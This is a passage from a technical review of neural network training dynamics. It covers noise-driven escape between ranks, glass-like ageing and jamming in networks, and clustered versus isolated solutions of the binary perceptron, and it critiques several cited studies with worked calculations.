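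Another experiment produced an error curve resembling grokking. The network started at rank 1 and trained on only 25 examples at β = 0.0025. Test error stayed well above training error for about 1,500 epochs, then fell sharply as the network learned the second feature. Unlike in standard grokking, training error also stayed on a plateau until then, because a linear network cannot memorise these noisy examples. Ersoy and Wiesner propose noise-driven escape over a barrier as one mechanism for grokking, but rival accounts explain it without a barrier.

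### Problems with the escape explanation

The main formula for the loss in Ersoy and Wiesner's paper gives the penalty as (β/2)u^(2/3), omitting the factor of 3 for the three layers. Including this factor changes which state is metastable. The paper's condition for zero slope is correct only with the factor, which also appears in an appendix. Ladewig and colleagues likewise sum the penalty over all layers.

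With the factor included, the weaker feature's unlearned state has a lower loss than its learned state whenever β is above 0.295. At β = 0.32, the rank-1 networks therefore start in the lower-loss state, and moving to rank 2 raises the penalised loss by about 0.020. Small errors in the feature's strength are unlikely to change which state has the lower loss. In a three-layer network, the β at which the two states have equal loss is always 84% of the β at which the learned state disappears. Ersoy and Wiesner observed that disappearance at 0.36, which puts the equal-loss point at about 0.302, still below 0.32.

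This undermines the claim that noise freed the networks from a metastable state and carried them to the global minimum. Noise strong enough to cross the barrier of 0.028 out of rank 1 could also cross the barrier of 0.009 back, and under the Kramers law the network would spend most of its time at rank 1. The starting state has the lowest penalised training loss, but it still performs worse on unseen data because it ignores a real feature. One figure caption gives β as 0.03, where rank 2 would have the lower loss, but the text and the description of the experiment both give 0.32.

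The barrier heights do not agree either. Ersoy and Wiesner place the top of the barrier at u = 0.41, which does not satisfy their own zero-slope condition at β = 0.32. The correct solution is u = 0.093, which gives a barrier of 0.028, about nine times their figure. The fitted value of 0.15 is about five times the corrected barrier.

They attribute the gap to the other directions, along which they assume the landscape is broader at the pass than in the valley. But a broad pass shortens the escape time, and their formula has the wrong sign. The correction also cannot change the slope of an Arrhenius plot, because it multiplies the escape time by a temperature-independent factor.

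The straight-line fit to five points is also weaker evidence of a barrier than its R² of 0.991 suggests. Ersoy and Wiesner measured time in epochs, and almost any process takes more epochs at a lower learning rate. If the delay were proportional to 1/η, with no barrier, a straight line fitted at the same five learning rates would still have an R² of 0.91.

The 5,500-epoch delay is hard to reconcile with that line. The learning rate in that run was 16 to 160 times higher than in the Arrhenius experiment, so the ratio of barrier to temperature was 16 to 160 times lower. If the ratio was only 0.1 in the 5,500-epoch run, it would be 16 at the lowest learning rate, and escape would take about eight million times as long, or more than 40 billion epochs. Ersoy and Wiesner report escape times for all five rates, so the ratio in the 5,500-epoch run must have been below 0.1, which is too low for the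 barrier to have held the network for thousands of epochs.

In the grokking-like run, β was 0.0025, so rank 2 clearly has the lower loss. However, the batch size was 64 and the training set had 25 examples, so unless the batches contained repeated examples, every batch was the whole training set and SGD had no sampling noise. If the network left a state without noise, it was never trapped there. Slow growth from small weights could explain the delay instead. If each layer's weight for the second feature started at 0.01, just outside the trap, plain gradient descent would take about 1,500 epochs to learn a feature of strength 0.8.

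### One-way jumps between ranks

Earlier work on the same kind of network found jumps in the opposite direction. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, studied matrix completion, in which a network is given some entries of a table and has to fill in the rest. A low-rank table has a simple pattern. A network can fit the visible entries with a rank that is too high, which gives a low training loss but wrong values for the missing entries.

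Wang and Jacot prove that, for small enough weight decay and learning rate, SGD can jump from a high-rank minimum to a lower-rank one but can never jump back. For each rank r, they define a region of weight space that contains all minima of rank r or less. SGD never leaves this region once inside. If r is at least 1, SGD also eventually enters the region from any starting point.

The three-weight example shows why the way back is closed. If each weight equals a, a batch that estimates the feature's strength as ŝ changes a by

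η(ŝa² − βa).

As a gets smaller, the data term falls in proportion to a², while the weight decay term falls only in proportion to a. On a batch that estimates the strength as ŝ, a weight below β/ŝ therefore shrinks. At β = 0.32, a weight of 0.04 could grow only if the batch overestimated a strength of 0.8 more than tenfold. A finite training set limits how large ŝ can be, so weights below some size shrink on every batch.

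Downward jumps happen when SGD draws a long run of examples from only part of the table. Weight decay then erases what the network had learned about the rest. Wang and Jacot prove a tiny lower bound on the probability of such a run, and they concede that the average wait can be "absurdly large".

They demonstrated a jump on a 2×2 table. The visible entries were 1, 0.25 and 1, so the missing entry had to be 4 for a rank-1 solution. With strong weight decay and a learning rate of 0.2, a three-layer network dropped from rank 2 to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. They also copied the network at different times and trained the copies with weaker weight decay and a lower learning rate. Only copies made after the jump filled in the missing entry correctly. On a harder table, none of five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did.

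The theorem assumes that SGD draws each example independently, but most training runs shuffle the data and use every example once per epoch. If training continues for too long, the model may drop below the correct rank and lose part of the pattern.

Wang and Jacot argue that their result rules out treating the noise in SGD as uniform thermal noise. Under uniform thermal noise, every jump is possible in both directions, and the system is more likely to be in states with low loss. In their networks, the rank determines which jumps can happen, and some jumps have a probability of exactly zero.

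Ersoy and Wiesner report jumps from rank 0 to rank 1 and from rank 1 to rank 2. They list Wang and Jacot's paper in their references but do not discuss the conflict. Wang and Jacot's theorem does not strictly apply to this experiment, because the task is different and β = 0.32 may be too large. However, Wang and Jacot expect the one-way property to hold for ordinary squared error as well.

The escape from rank 0 is the hardest to explain, because there the argument that the weights shrink holds even when β is not small. Once the weights are small enough, weight decay at β = 0.32 and a learning rate of 0.08 reduces them by a factor of e about every 39 steps. Over 7,000 epochs of eight steps each, they would shrink by a factor of about e^1400, and a computer would round them to zero. If the rank-0 networks did start with such small weights, something other than SGD noise must have made the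 weights grow again.

Ersoy and Wiesner could test whether noise ended the delays by saving the weights of a trapped network and continuing to train one copy with batches of 64 and another with the full training set. If both copies reached the higher rank after similar delays, noise would not be the cause. If only the copy trained with batches of 64 did, recording the strength of its second feature at every step would show whether it crossed the predicted barrier at u = 0.093.

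## Is neural network training glassy?

Unlike a metastable state, a glass has no single barrier or typical waiting time. *After equilibration* (2026) defines glasses as systems that lack an obvious form of order but take extremely long, perhaps forever, to reach equilibrium. The atoms in window glass, for example, are as disordered as those in a liquid but hardly move.

Physicists make a glass by quickly cooling, or quenching, a hot liquid. As the temperature falls, the relaxation time (how long the particles take to lose their earlier arrangement) grows so steeply that the liquid can't keep up with the cooling and falls out of equilibrium. In idealised theories, the relaxation time diverges, or becomes infinite, at some temperature above absolute zero. The particles also show caging, in which each one rattles in the gap between its neighbours for a long time before it escapes. The material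 also ages, meaning that its motion slows over time even at constant temperature.

Training from random weights begins much like a quench, and several groups have measured whether the other signs of a glass follow.

### Why old glasses move slowly

*After equilibration* describes a minimal model of ageing by the physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud. The system sits in a trap of depth E until heat lifts it out, which takes a mean time of τ₀e^(E/T), and then falls into another trap at random. The depths follow an exponential distribution with mean T_g. Deep traps are rare, but they hold the system exponentially longer. The share of traps with a mean holding time above τ is

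(τ₀/τ)^(T/T_g).

At a temperature of T_g/2, one trap in 10 holds the system for more than 100τ₀ and one in 100 for more than 10,000τ₀. The mean holding time over all traps is infinite. After visiting 100 traps, the system has typically spent most of its time in a single trap that held it for about 10,000τ₀. The longer the system has been running, the deeper its current trap is likely to be, and the longer it takes to move to the next one.

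Ageing does not require traps, however. The p-spin model ages because it runs out of downhill directions, and even a single weight can age on a landscape with one minimum, no barriers and no disorder. With the loss w⁴/4, gradient descent in small steps follows dw/dt = −w³, so w eventually shrinks as 1/√(2t). The time needed to halve w then grows in proportion to the weight's age, from 300 units at t = 100 to 3,000 units at t = 1,000. Ageing therefore shows that a system has not settled, but not what is slowing it down.

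### Reading the motion of the weights

The main measurement is the mean square displacement Δ(t_w, t_w + t) from the first section. It is the average squared distance that the weights cover in a time t, starting when the run has age t_w. Researchers plot it against t with logarithmic scales on both axes:

- Weights that wander freely give a straight line with a slope of 1.
- Caged weights give a curve that rises, stays flat and rises again. The height of the flat part reflects the size of the cage, and its length shows how long escape takes.
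- If the system ages, curves for larger t_w lie further to the right.

A glass can show caging and ageing together. Its curves for different ages coincide at short times, because rattling inside a cage does not depend on age, and separate later, because older systems take longer to escape. *Comparing Dynamics* includes such curves for a simulated p-spin system quenched to a temperature of 0.5, below its transition at about 0.61.

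Two ordinary effects can produce these signs in a network without glassy dynamics. SGD noise often weakens as the loss falls, so the weights may slow down simply because the effective temperature is dropping. Weight decay can also produce a flat curve at long times, because it limits how far the weights can move.

### Ageing that stops

Baity-Jesi and colleagues measured four kinds of network on the image collections MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100:

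- a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units
- a small fully connected network with about 90,000 weights
- a small convolutional network with about 60,000 weights
- ResNet18, a deeper image classifier with about 20 million weights.

They trained each network with SGD at a constant learning rate, usually continuing long after it had classified every training image correctly. To correct for changes in gradient noise, they divided the displacement by the variance of the gradient across training examples at age t_w.

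Training went through three stages. At first the loss barely changed, and the displacement did not depend on age. Then the loss fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and the networks aged. Ageing stopped once the loss was close to zero. The corrected curves for different ages then coincided, and the weights seemed to diffuse along the bottom of the landscape. The ResNet18 run was too short to fully reach this last stage.

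These networks thus learned during the ageing stage, which delayed them but did not prevent them from reaching the lowest training loss.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues give several reasons to think that barriers did not cause the slowdown. Crossing large barriers would have taken far longer than these runs lasted. The curves had no flat middle section, so they showed no sign of cages. The network with 10,000 hidden units also aged, although a related theorem suggests that such a wide network has no barriers to cross. They instead attribute the slowdown to a growing number of nearly flat directions, based on earlier measurements of the Hessian; they did not count those directions in this experiment.

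Baity-Jesi and colleagues cut one network to 10 hidden units, and its loss levelled off well above zero. This network moved differently, with displacement curves that coincided at short times and separated later, as in a glass. The researchers suggest that it may have been trapped in bad local minima.

A loss above zero does not prove that the network was trapped, because it may be too small to fit the data perfectly. Its lowest possible loss is unknown. The team leaves open whether a much better solution exists that would take an enormous time to find.

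### The jamming analogy

The difference between the large and small networks led Baity-Jesi and colleagues to conjecture a phase transition, an abrupt change in behaviour as the network grows. In *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018) compare this transition to jamming, which happens when soft particles are packed so densely that they lock into a rigid solid.

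At low density, the particles can all avoid touching, so their energy is zero. Above a critical density, some must overlap, and every overlap adds energy. Each training example likewise places a constraint on the network, and adds to the loss only if the output misses the required margin. Density corresponds to the number of examples per weight, so an overparameterised network corresponds to particles at low density.

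The analogy suggests why overparameterised networks avoid bad minima. Just above zero loss, the Hessian is the sum of two parts:

- Each unsatisfied example can make the loss curve upwards in at most one direction.
- The curvature of the network's own outputs can make the loss curve downwards in some number of directions, N₋.

At a local minimum, the upward curvature must outweigh the downward curvature in every direction, which requires at least N₋ unsatisfied examples. If N₋ is a fixed fraction C₀ of the number of weights N, a training set with fewer than C₀N examples cannot trap the network in a bad minimum. If C₀ were 0.5, a network with 10,000 weights would need at least 5,000 unsatisfied examples to be trapped.

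This argument does not prove the result for every network, because it assumes that the output stays sensitive to all the weights during training. Geiger and colleagues observed this in their examples. The argument does not apply to the bad minima that Ding, Li and Sun found in networks of any width, because they chose targets for which the curvature of the outputs raises the loss.

The details of the transition resemble the jamming of ellipses more than that of spheres. Spheres jam when the number of contacts equals the number of ways the particles can move. Ellipses can jam with fewer contacts, which leaves many exactly flat directions at the transition. Geiger and colleagues argue that networks do the same. They also found that the numbers of examples that narrowly meet or miss the margin follow power laws. In particle packings, such laws accompany avalanches, in which a small movement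 sets off rearrangements of many sizes. They infer that, during training near the transition, the set of examples the network fits is prone to sudden changes.

The choice of loss function affects how sharp the transition looks. *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects loss landscape and generalization* (2018) explains that the cross-entropy loss reaches zero only if the weights grow without limit. An overparameterised network with this loss keeps changing throughout training, so the measured transition depends on when training stops.

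In double descent, test error peaks at this same transition. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that averaging several networks slightly larger than the threshold gives nearly the best performance.

Jamming concerns whether all the constraints can hold at once, and it can occur without thermal noise, whereas a glass transition concerns how slowly a system with thermal noise relaxes. Evidence for jamming therefore does not establish whether the network also shows caging, aging or a diverging relaxation time.

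### Ten thousand networks

Kerr Winter and Janssen looked for these signs in about 10,000 networks, many of which trained for more than 100 hours of processor time. The main task was to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST, with each image reduced to 10 numbers. The networks had six hidden layers and between 4,830 and 34,522 weights. The researchers repeated much of the analysis on CIFAR-10.

They first measured the final loss for different network sizes and strengths of weight decay, λ. Without weight decay, it fell from about 10⁻² to about 10⁻¹⁰ at the jamming transition, near 0.18 weights per training example, or about 10,800 weights for 60,000 images. Even above this transition, runs from some starting weights did not reach zero loss.

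The other transition was near λ = 0.03. Above this value, weight decay dominates and the only minimum has every weight at zero. This network has the lowest penalised loss, but it has learned nothing, so it performs poorly on unseen data and does not behave as intended. Below the transition, different starting weights led to different minima.

To measure how the weights move, Kerr Winter and Janssen trained the networks with SGD, then replaced the SGD noise with uniform artificial noise at a chosen temperature T. They tracked the overlap, the share of weights that have moved less than a small distance ε since age t_w. They defined the relaxation time as the time the overlap takes to fall to 90%.

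At high temperatures, the relaxation time was proportional to 1/T, as it is for freely diffusing particles. Below a certain temperature, it stopped changing in underparameterised networks and in networks with weight decay, because the slope of the loss kept moving their weights even when the noise was negligible. In overparameterised networks, it remained proportional to 1/T down to the lowest temperatures. Their relaxation time becomes infinite only at T = 0, where neither noise nor slope remains to move the weights. The relaxation time did not diverge above zero temperature in any of these networks, whereas it does in theories of glass.

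The displacement curves showed no caging. Some had a short flat stretch at low temperatures, but it also appeared at T = 0, where there is no noise to carry weights out of a cage. With ordinary SGD and weight decay, the curves flattened near 10⁻⁴ at long times, which is about what weight decay alone would produce. Kerr Winter and Janssen suggest that the landscape's basins are so irregularly shaped that no typical cage size exists.

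**The shape of the decay.** After they rescaled time to allow for temperature, the overlap fell as t^(−0.48). They note that this is close to t^(−0.5), a prediction of mode-coupling theory, which describes how liquids slow down as they approach the glass state. But free diffusion gives the same law. For weights that wander independently with diffusion constant D, the overlap at long times is approximately

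ε/√(πDt),

which also falls as t^(−0.5). The exponent therefore cannot distinguish a glass from freely wandering weights. Another apparent match concerned the final overlap, which varied as T^(−0.48). Kerr Winter and Janssen themselves trace that one to weight decay.

At low temperatures, the weights split into a fast-moving group and a slow-moving group. Glasses also contain mobile and immobile regions, but those arise because neighbouring particles block one another, and weights have no such neighbours. Overparameterised networks showed the split on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. No one knows what distinguishes the fast weights from the slow ones.

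**Ageing.** At low temperatures, underparameterised networks and those with weight decay slowed down with age, more strongly with weight decay. The ages tested, 20,000 to 150,000 steps, span too narrow a range to establish a law. Noise was negligible at these temperatures, so the weights were mostly moving down the loss gradient. They may have slowed for the same reason as the single weight with loss w⁴/4.

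Kerr Winter and Janssen found no ageing in overparameterised networks. This seems to contradict *Comparing Dynamics*, but the two studies measured different stages of training. *Comparing Dynamics* found ageing while the loss was falling, whereas Kerr Winter and Janssen started measuring after SGD had brought the loss close to zero.

### Ageing on simple landscapes

If a rough landscape caused ageing, networks with many minima should age differently from networks with few. Herrera Segura, Montoya and Tapias tested this in *Subaging in underparametrized Deep Neural Networks* (2022), using networks of about 70 weights, small enough that earlier researchers had searched their landscapes for minima. The task was to predict which of four stable shapes a group of three atoms would settle into.

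The searches had found about 10 minima with one hidden layer, 1,000 with two and 10,000 with three, but all three networks aged in the same way. The time a network needed to cover a fixed distance grew as a power of its age, with an exponent below 1, which physicists call subageing. On MNIST, the exponent was 0.709 ± 0.017 for all the underparameterised widths tested, so a network ten times older took about five times as long to cover the same distance.

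Herrera Segura and colleagues also trained a chain with three hidden layers of one unit each. A day-long search found only one pair of minima, yet the chain's motion slowed with age much as it did in the larger networks. This is strong evidence that ageing in a small network does not require a landscape full of traps. They did not correct for changes in SGD noise, but the loss had nearly levelled off by then, so the noise may have changed little.

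At long times, the curves for different ages came back together. According to the paper, standard models of glasses have no equivalent of this.

### Bach chorales and the fitting threshold

Hertz and Tyrcha (2025), in *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks*, studied recurrent networks close to the minimum size needed to fit their training data. They trained the networks to predict the next chord in 80 Bach chorales, which gave 4,597 training examples.

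For each network depth, they recorded how long the loss took to reach a target. The time grew sharply as they made the layers narrower, roughly in proportion to

1/(w − w_c),

where w is the number of units per layer and w_c is a critical width. For a target of 0.01 bits per output, w_c was about 110 with one hidden layer, 64 with two and 36 with five. The same pattern appeared with other chorales, and with a hinge loss and no SGD noise.

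This is the closest that any of these experiments comes to a diverging relaxation time. Hertz and Tyrcha compare it to the slowing of spin glasses near a phase transition, but a simpler explanation is possible. Suppose the loss after training time τ is L∞ + A/τ, where L∞ is its final value and A is a constant. The time to reach a target ℓ is then A/(ℓ − L∞). If L∞ falls steadily as the layers widen, ℓ − L∞ is proportional to w − w_c, which gives the observed law. In the two-layer networks, the loss did approach its final value as a power of time, with exponents of 0.83 near the critical width and 1.16 above it. Training may therefore slow near w_c only because the target is close to the lowest loss the network can reach. The power-law decay of the loss remains unexplained.

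Hertz and Tyrcha also measured ageing in networks with two hidden layers. They corrected for SGD noise throughout each run, and the training times they list imply a constant average learning rate of 0.0004. The noise generally grew during training, so weakening noise cannot explain why the weights slowed down.

In the underparameterised network, with 30 units per layer, the curves for different ages nearly coincided when plotted against t/t_w. A network twice as old took about twice as long to move the same distance, as in several spin-glass models. With 90 units per layer, the network aged at first, but the pattern broke down as the loss approached its final value. This agrees with *Comparing Dynamics*. Signs of the breakdown were already present in the network with 68 units per layer, close to the critical width.

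The curves for all three widths also coincided at short times, but they kept rising, so they do not show caging. Hertz and Tyrcha write that Kerr Winter and Janssen observed something similar and called it caging, but Kerr Winter and Janssen report finding no caging. The ageing results come from single runs because each run took so long.

In every case where Hertz and Tyrcha measured the test loss, it reached its lowest point early and then rose. The slow late stage of training brought the network closer to the lowest training loss but worsened its predictions on unseen music.

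### Measurements since 2025

Averages over a whole network can hide slow layers. *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine* (Huang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) simulated a 10-layer network at a very low temperature, with the activities of the hidden units free to move along with the weights. Trained on MNIST digits, the network reached up to about 98% test accuracy. The middle layers behaved like a liquid and settled after about 10,000 time units. Layers near the input and output behaved like a solid, and some had not lost their earlier arrangement after 500,000 time units.

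Test accuracy improved mainly during the ageing stage, so ageing again accompanied learning. The result shows that one network can contain both fast and slow layers. However, the machine does not use SGD or backpropagation, the usual method of computing gradients, so the result does not show that ordinary training produces such layers.

Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, report ageing in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They trained a one-layer transformer on a modular arithmetic task that produces grokking. They copied the network at different ages, disturbed the copies slightly, and measured how similar their weights remained. Copies made at the start drifted apart, then their similarity stayed roughly constant for a long time before they drifted apart again. Copies made after 100 or 1,000 epochs stayed nearly identical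 for much longer.

Chan and colleagues interpret this as the two-step relaxation of a glass. However, two copies can stay similar while travelling a long way together, so their similarity does not show whether either is caged. Chan and colleagues also measured the weights' path and found that the weights moved slowly along an almost straight line. A caged particle would instead cover a long path but end up near its starting point. The result therefore fits slow drift through a narrow channel better than caging.

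Two other papers offer weaker evidence. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) reports that a measure of coupling between the units of a digit classifier fell with the logarithm of training time, as energies often do in ageing materials. But establishing ageing requires comparing the network's motion at different ages, not just observing slow decay. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) assumes that the motion of a simplified type of network has a fast, steady part and a slow, ageing part, and derives equations for ageing from that assumption. It therefore shows how to describe ageing if it occurs.

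### The analogy, sign by sign

| Sign of a glass | What the measurements show | Weight as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of equilibrium | The loss falls slowly, often as a logarithm or power of time. Large networks nearly settle once it is close to zero. | Weak, because gradient descent towards a flat minimum does the same. |
| Ageing | Underparameterised networks and networks with weight decay age. Other large networks age only while the loss is falling. | Good evidence of slow, unsettled motion, but not of traps, since a chain of single units also ages. |
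| Caging | Kerr Winter and Janssen found none. The curves of the network with 10 hidden units coincide at short times, which hints at it. | Mostly against the analogy. |
| Diverging relaxation time | None at any temperature above zero. Training times grow sharply near a critical width. | Against a glass transition on cooling. The effect of width has a simpler possible explanation. |
| Uneven motion | Weights split into fast and slow groups at low temperatures. | Suggestive, but the cause is unknown. |
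| Trapping at high energy | Small networks level off above zero loss. | Undecided, because their lowest possible loss is unknown. |
| Jamming | Networks go from failing to fit the data to fitting them near a threshold size. | Strong evidence for the analogy with packed particles, but not for glassy motion. |

The term "glassy" describes the slow training dynamics of small or heavily constrained networks better than the dynamics of large networks that can reach zero loss. Even for small networks, it describes the motion without identifying a cause. Observing ageing therefore doesn't establish that a run is in a bad minimum or that more noise would free it.

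### The gap at the scale of language models

The networks in these experiments were small by current standards. The largest in *Comparing Dynamics* had tens of millions of weights. (The paper gives about 3 × 10⁸ for the network with 10,000 hidden units, but with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR image it would have about 3 × 10⁷.) Kerr Winter and Janssen could not enlarge the network and the dataset together, which is how physicists normally check whether a transition sharpens with size. A relaxation time can diverge only in an infinitely large system, and in a small one the divergence may be too blurred to recognise.

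In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) compared eight trained models with 156 untrained ones and interpreted the training of Pythia-1.4B, which has about 1.4 billion weights, as a phase transition. They tracked how the model's internal representation of a text changes from layer to layer. Their time axis is therefore depth within the network, so the results do not show whether the weights change more slowly as training continues. Farid, who treats layers, training steps and generated tokens as three separate measures of time, notes that many correspondences between language models and dynamical systems have yet to be worked out.

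Researchers could test a language model for ageing with existing methods. They could save its weights at widely spaced points in training, continue training from each, and, after correcting for gradient noise, compare how far the weights move. They would have to hold the learning rate constant during the test, because lowering it slows the weights even without ageing. They would also need to measure layers separately, in case some settle much earlier than others.

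The small-scale results do not clearly predict whether language models age. Language models usually train on many more tokens than they have weights, and their training loss stays well above zero, so they resemble the underparameterised networks that age. But much of that remaining loss comes from text that no model could predict exactly, and neighbouring tokens are not independent constraints. The threshold of 0.18 weights per example, measured on digits with a hinge loss, therefore cannot be used to determine which side of the transition a language model is on.

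## Frozen solutions in networks with binary weights

The weights in the previous sections can change by arbitrarily small amounts. If each weight can only be +1 or −1, the smallest possible change reverses the sign of one weight, and the set of perfect solutions looks very different. Researchers study this case with the binary perceptron, a single unit with N such weights that must satisfy a condition on every training example. Nearly all its solutions seem to lie far apart. Several simple algorithms still find solutions, although physicists had expected this separation to prevent any practical algorithm from doing so.

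### The model and its capacity

Each training example x is a list of N random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The unit computes the weighted sum w·x, which typically has a size of about √N. The model has two versions:

- In the one-sided version, every example must satisfy w·x ≥ κ√N. With κ = 0, this is the same as learning random yes-or-no labels.
- In the symmetric version, every example must satisfy |w·x| ≤ κ√N. This version is easier to analyse.

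Each example is a constraint on all the weights at once. The constraint density α is the number of constraints per weight, and the capacity is the density above which a large network almost certainly has no solution.

For the symmetric version, a short calculation gives the capacity. With κ = 1, a given setting of the weights meets a random constraint with probability p = 0.683, the chance that a normal variable lies within one standard deviation of its mean. It meets all αN constraints with probability p^(αN). There are 2^N settings, so the average number of solutions is

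2^N p^(αN) = exp(N(ln 2 + α ln p)).

The exponent reaches zero at α = ln 2 / (−ln p) = 0.693/0.382, or about 1.82. Above this density, the average number of solutions shrinks to zero as N grows. Below it, the average grows with N, and at α = 1 a network with 1,000 weights has on average about 10¹³⁵ solutions among its 10³⁰¹ possible settings.

A large average does not guarantee that a typical training set has any solutions, because a few unusual training sets could account for most of the solutions. In the one-sided version with κ = 0, the same calculation gives a capacity of 1, but Krauth and Mézard calculated a value of only about 0.83 in 1989. In the symmetric version, the same calculation gives the correct capacity.

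### Why typical solutions are isolated

A weight is frozen if reversing it breaks at least one constraint. In a typical solution, every weight is frozen. Typical solutions are also isolated, meaning that every other solution differs from them in at least a fixed fraction of the weights.

To see why, start from a typical solution and reverse a small fraction β of its weights. The number of ways to choose them is about exp(N H(β)), where H(β) = −β ln β − (1 − β) ln(1 − β). With κ = 1, each constraint then fails with probability of about 0.57√β. The expected number of solutions at this distance is therefore roughly

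exp(N[H(β) + α ln(1 − 0.57√β)]).

As β approaches zero, √β shrinks more slowly than H(β), so close to the solution the broken constraints outweigh the number of choices, and the expected number of neighbours is almost zero. The exponent first becomes positive at β = 0.002% for α = 0.1, at 1.1% for α = 1 and at 5.5% for α = 1.5. In a network of 10,000 weights, the nearest other solution would differ in about 110 weights at α = 1. At α = 0.1, the calculated distance is less than one weight, so isolation would not be noticeable at this size.

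*Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses* (Huang and Kabashima, 2014) used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from spin-glass physics, to calculate that typical solutions of the one-sided version are isolated at every density. *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron* (Perkins and Xu, 2021) proved isolation for the symmetric version at every density below capacity. The proof assumed that a certain function has a simple shape, which the paper checked only by plotting the function. *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron* (Abbe, Li and Sly, 2021) removed this assumption, but isolation in the one-sided version is still unproven.

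The training loss here is the number of broken constraints, so a run that reaches a frozen solution has zero loss and has succeeded. A stuck run sits in a local minimum that still breaks some constraints. Huang and Kabashima argue that these metastable states greatly outnumber the solutions and trap any search that flips only a few weights at a time. The isolation of the solutions would then make success rare, but the search would get stuck in the metastable states.

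### Algorithms that succeed anyway

On this account, learning should take exponentially long in large networks at any fixed density. But Kim and Roche proved in 1998 that a fast algorithm solves the one-sided version with κ = 0 at densities below 0.005. Li, Schramm and Zhou raised the proven limit to 0.1 in *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024).

In experiments, some heuristic methods work at much higher densities. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, list four that work up to densities between 0.69 and 0.75, close to the capacity of 0.83. Their running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the network, while that of simulated annealing, which searches with gradually weakening random noise, grows exponentially.

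Baldassi and colleagues took a random walk from each solution that the heuristics found, reversing one weight at a time and visiting only other solutions. The walks covered distances proportional to N, which would be impossible from an isolated solution. The heuristics were therefore finding large clusters of neighbouring solutions.

Isolated solutions are far more numerous and would hide these clusters, so Baldassi and colleagues weighted each solution by 𝒩(d)^y, where 𝒩(d) is the number of other solutions at distance d and a larger y favours crowded regions. Their local entropy, (1/N) ln 𝒩(d), was positive at small distances in the most crowded regions, at every density below capacity. Near the centre of a cluster, almost every setting of the weights was a solution.

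Up to a density of about 0.77, the local entropy rose steadily with distance. Above that, the calculation gave impossible values at some distances. Baldassi and colleagues speculate that the connected structure around the dense regions breaks up near this density, which would explain why the heuristics stop working at a similar one. *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons* (2025) supports their picture of the clusters with a different method. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) finds the same combination of isolated and clustered solutions when weights can take more than two values.

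Baldassi and colleagues also used the idea to design a new algorithm, a random search that favours high local entropy instead of few broken constraints. It avoided local minima up to a density of at least 0.65.

Clustered solutions also tend to predict new examples better than isolated ones. This comparison requires a teacher-student version of the problem, because random labels contain no pattern to learn. In this version, typical isolated solutions have the lowest possible training loss but do not reach the best performance on unseen data. The teacher's own weights are also an isolated solution but make no errors, so isolation alone does not cause poor predictions.

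### What is known about the clusters

Clusters form around solutions that satisfy the constraints with a margin. Suppose κ = 1 and a solution has every |w·x| below 0.9√N. In a network of a million weights, every |w·x| is then at least 100 below its limit, while reversing one weight changes it by at most about 15. Reversing any single weight therefore gives another solution. Solutions with this margin are extremely rare, making up about one in 10³⁴ even with only 1,000 weights and α = 1.

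Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that the symmetric binary perceptron has large clusters of solutions at every constraint density below capacity. Their proof uses solutions that satisfy the constraints with room to spare. A path that reverses one weight at a time and stays within the cluster connects any two of its solutions, and some pairs differ in a fixed fraction of their weights. At low enough density, one cluster contains two solutions that differ in every weight.

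They also proved that an algorithm with running time proportional to N² finds solutions in this widest cluster. It sets most of the weights arbitrarily and divides the rest into several blocks. For each block in turn, it selects the constraints whose sums are farthest from zero and sets each weight in the block by a weighted majority vote among them, which pushes those sums back towards zero. Later rounds handle fewer constraints and use fewer weights.

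The clusters exist even at densities where no fast algorithm is known, so they alone do not explain where algorithms fail. In *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable*, Barbier (2026) looks for paths of neighbouring solutions that a search could follow. According to this calculation, such paths exist only below a critical density, where local algorithms can reach them. Abbe and colleagues proved that some connected solutions exist up to capacity, so the critical density cannot be where all of them disappear. It may be where the particular kind of path that Barbier counts disappears.

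Researchers have also studied whether algorithms can ever find the isolated solutions. Most of their results concern stable algorithms, for which a small change in the training data changes only a small share of the resulting weights. In *Hardness of sampling solutions from the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*, El Alaoui and Gamarnik (2024) proved that stable algorithms cannot pick solutions uniformly at random, even approximately, at any density. They left open whether a stable algorithm could find a few special isolated solutions.

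Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, largely ruled this out for the one-sided version. Suppose a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability s. Their argument has four steps:

1. Change the training data slightly and run the algorithm again. Its output hardly moves, so with probability of about s, the neighbourhood of the first output contains exactly one solution to the new data.
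2. An isolated solution meets at least one constraint only barely. After the change, no single setting in the neighbourhood is a solution with probability much above one half. It is therefore possible to divide the neighbourhood into two parts whose chances of containing a solution multiply to at least 2s²/9.
3. Settings close to each other produce similar sums, so a solution in one part never makes a solution in the other less likely. Both parts therefore contain a solution with probability of at least 2s²/9.
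4. The neighbourhood contains more than one solution with probability of at most 1 − s. Hence 2s²/9 ≤ 1 − s, which limits s to about 0.842.

Gong and colleagues also proved that a stable algorithm that nearly always finds a solution almost never finds an isolated one. This applies to Kim and Roche's algorithm, which is known to be stable. The 0.842 limit still allows frequent success, and reducing it to zero is an open problem. For the symmetric version, the proof covers only solutions isolated up to a distance of about √N weights, a fraction of the total that shrinks to zero as the network grows.

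### The overlap gap property

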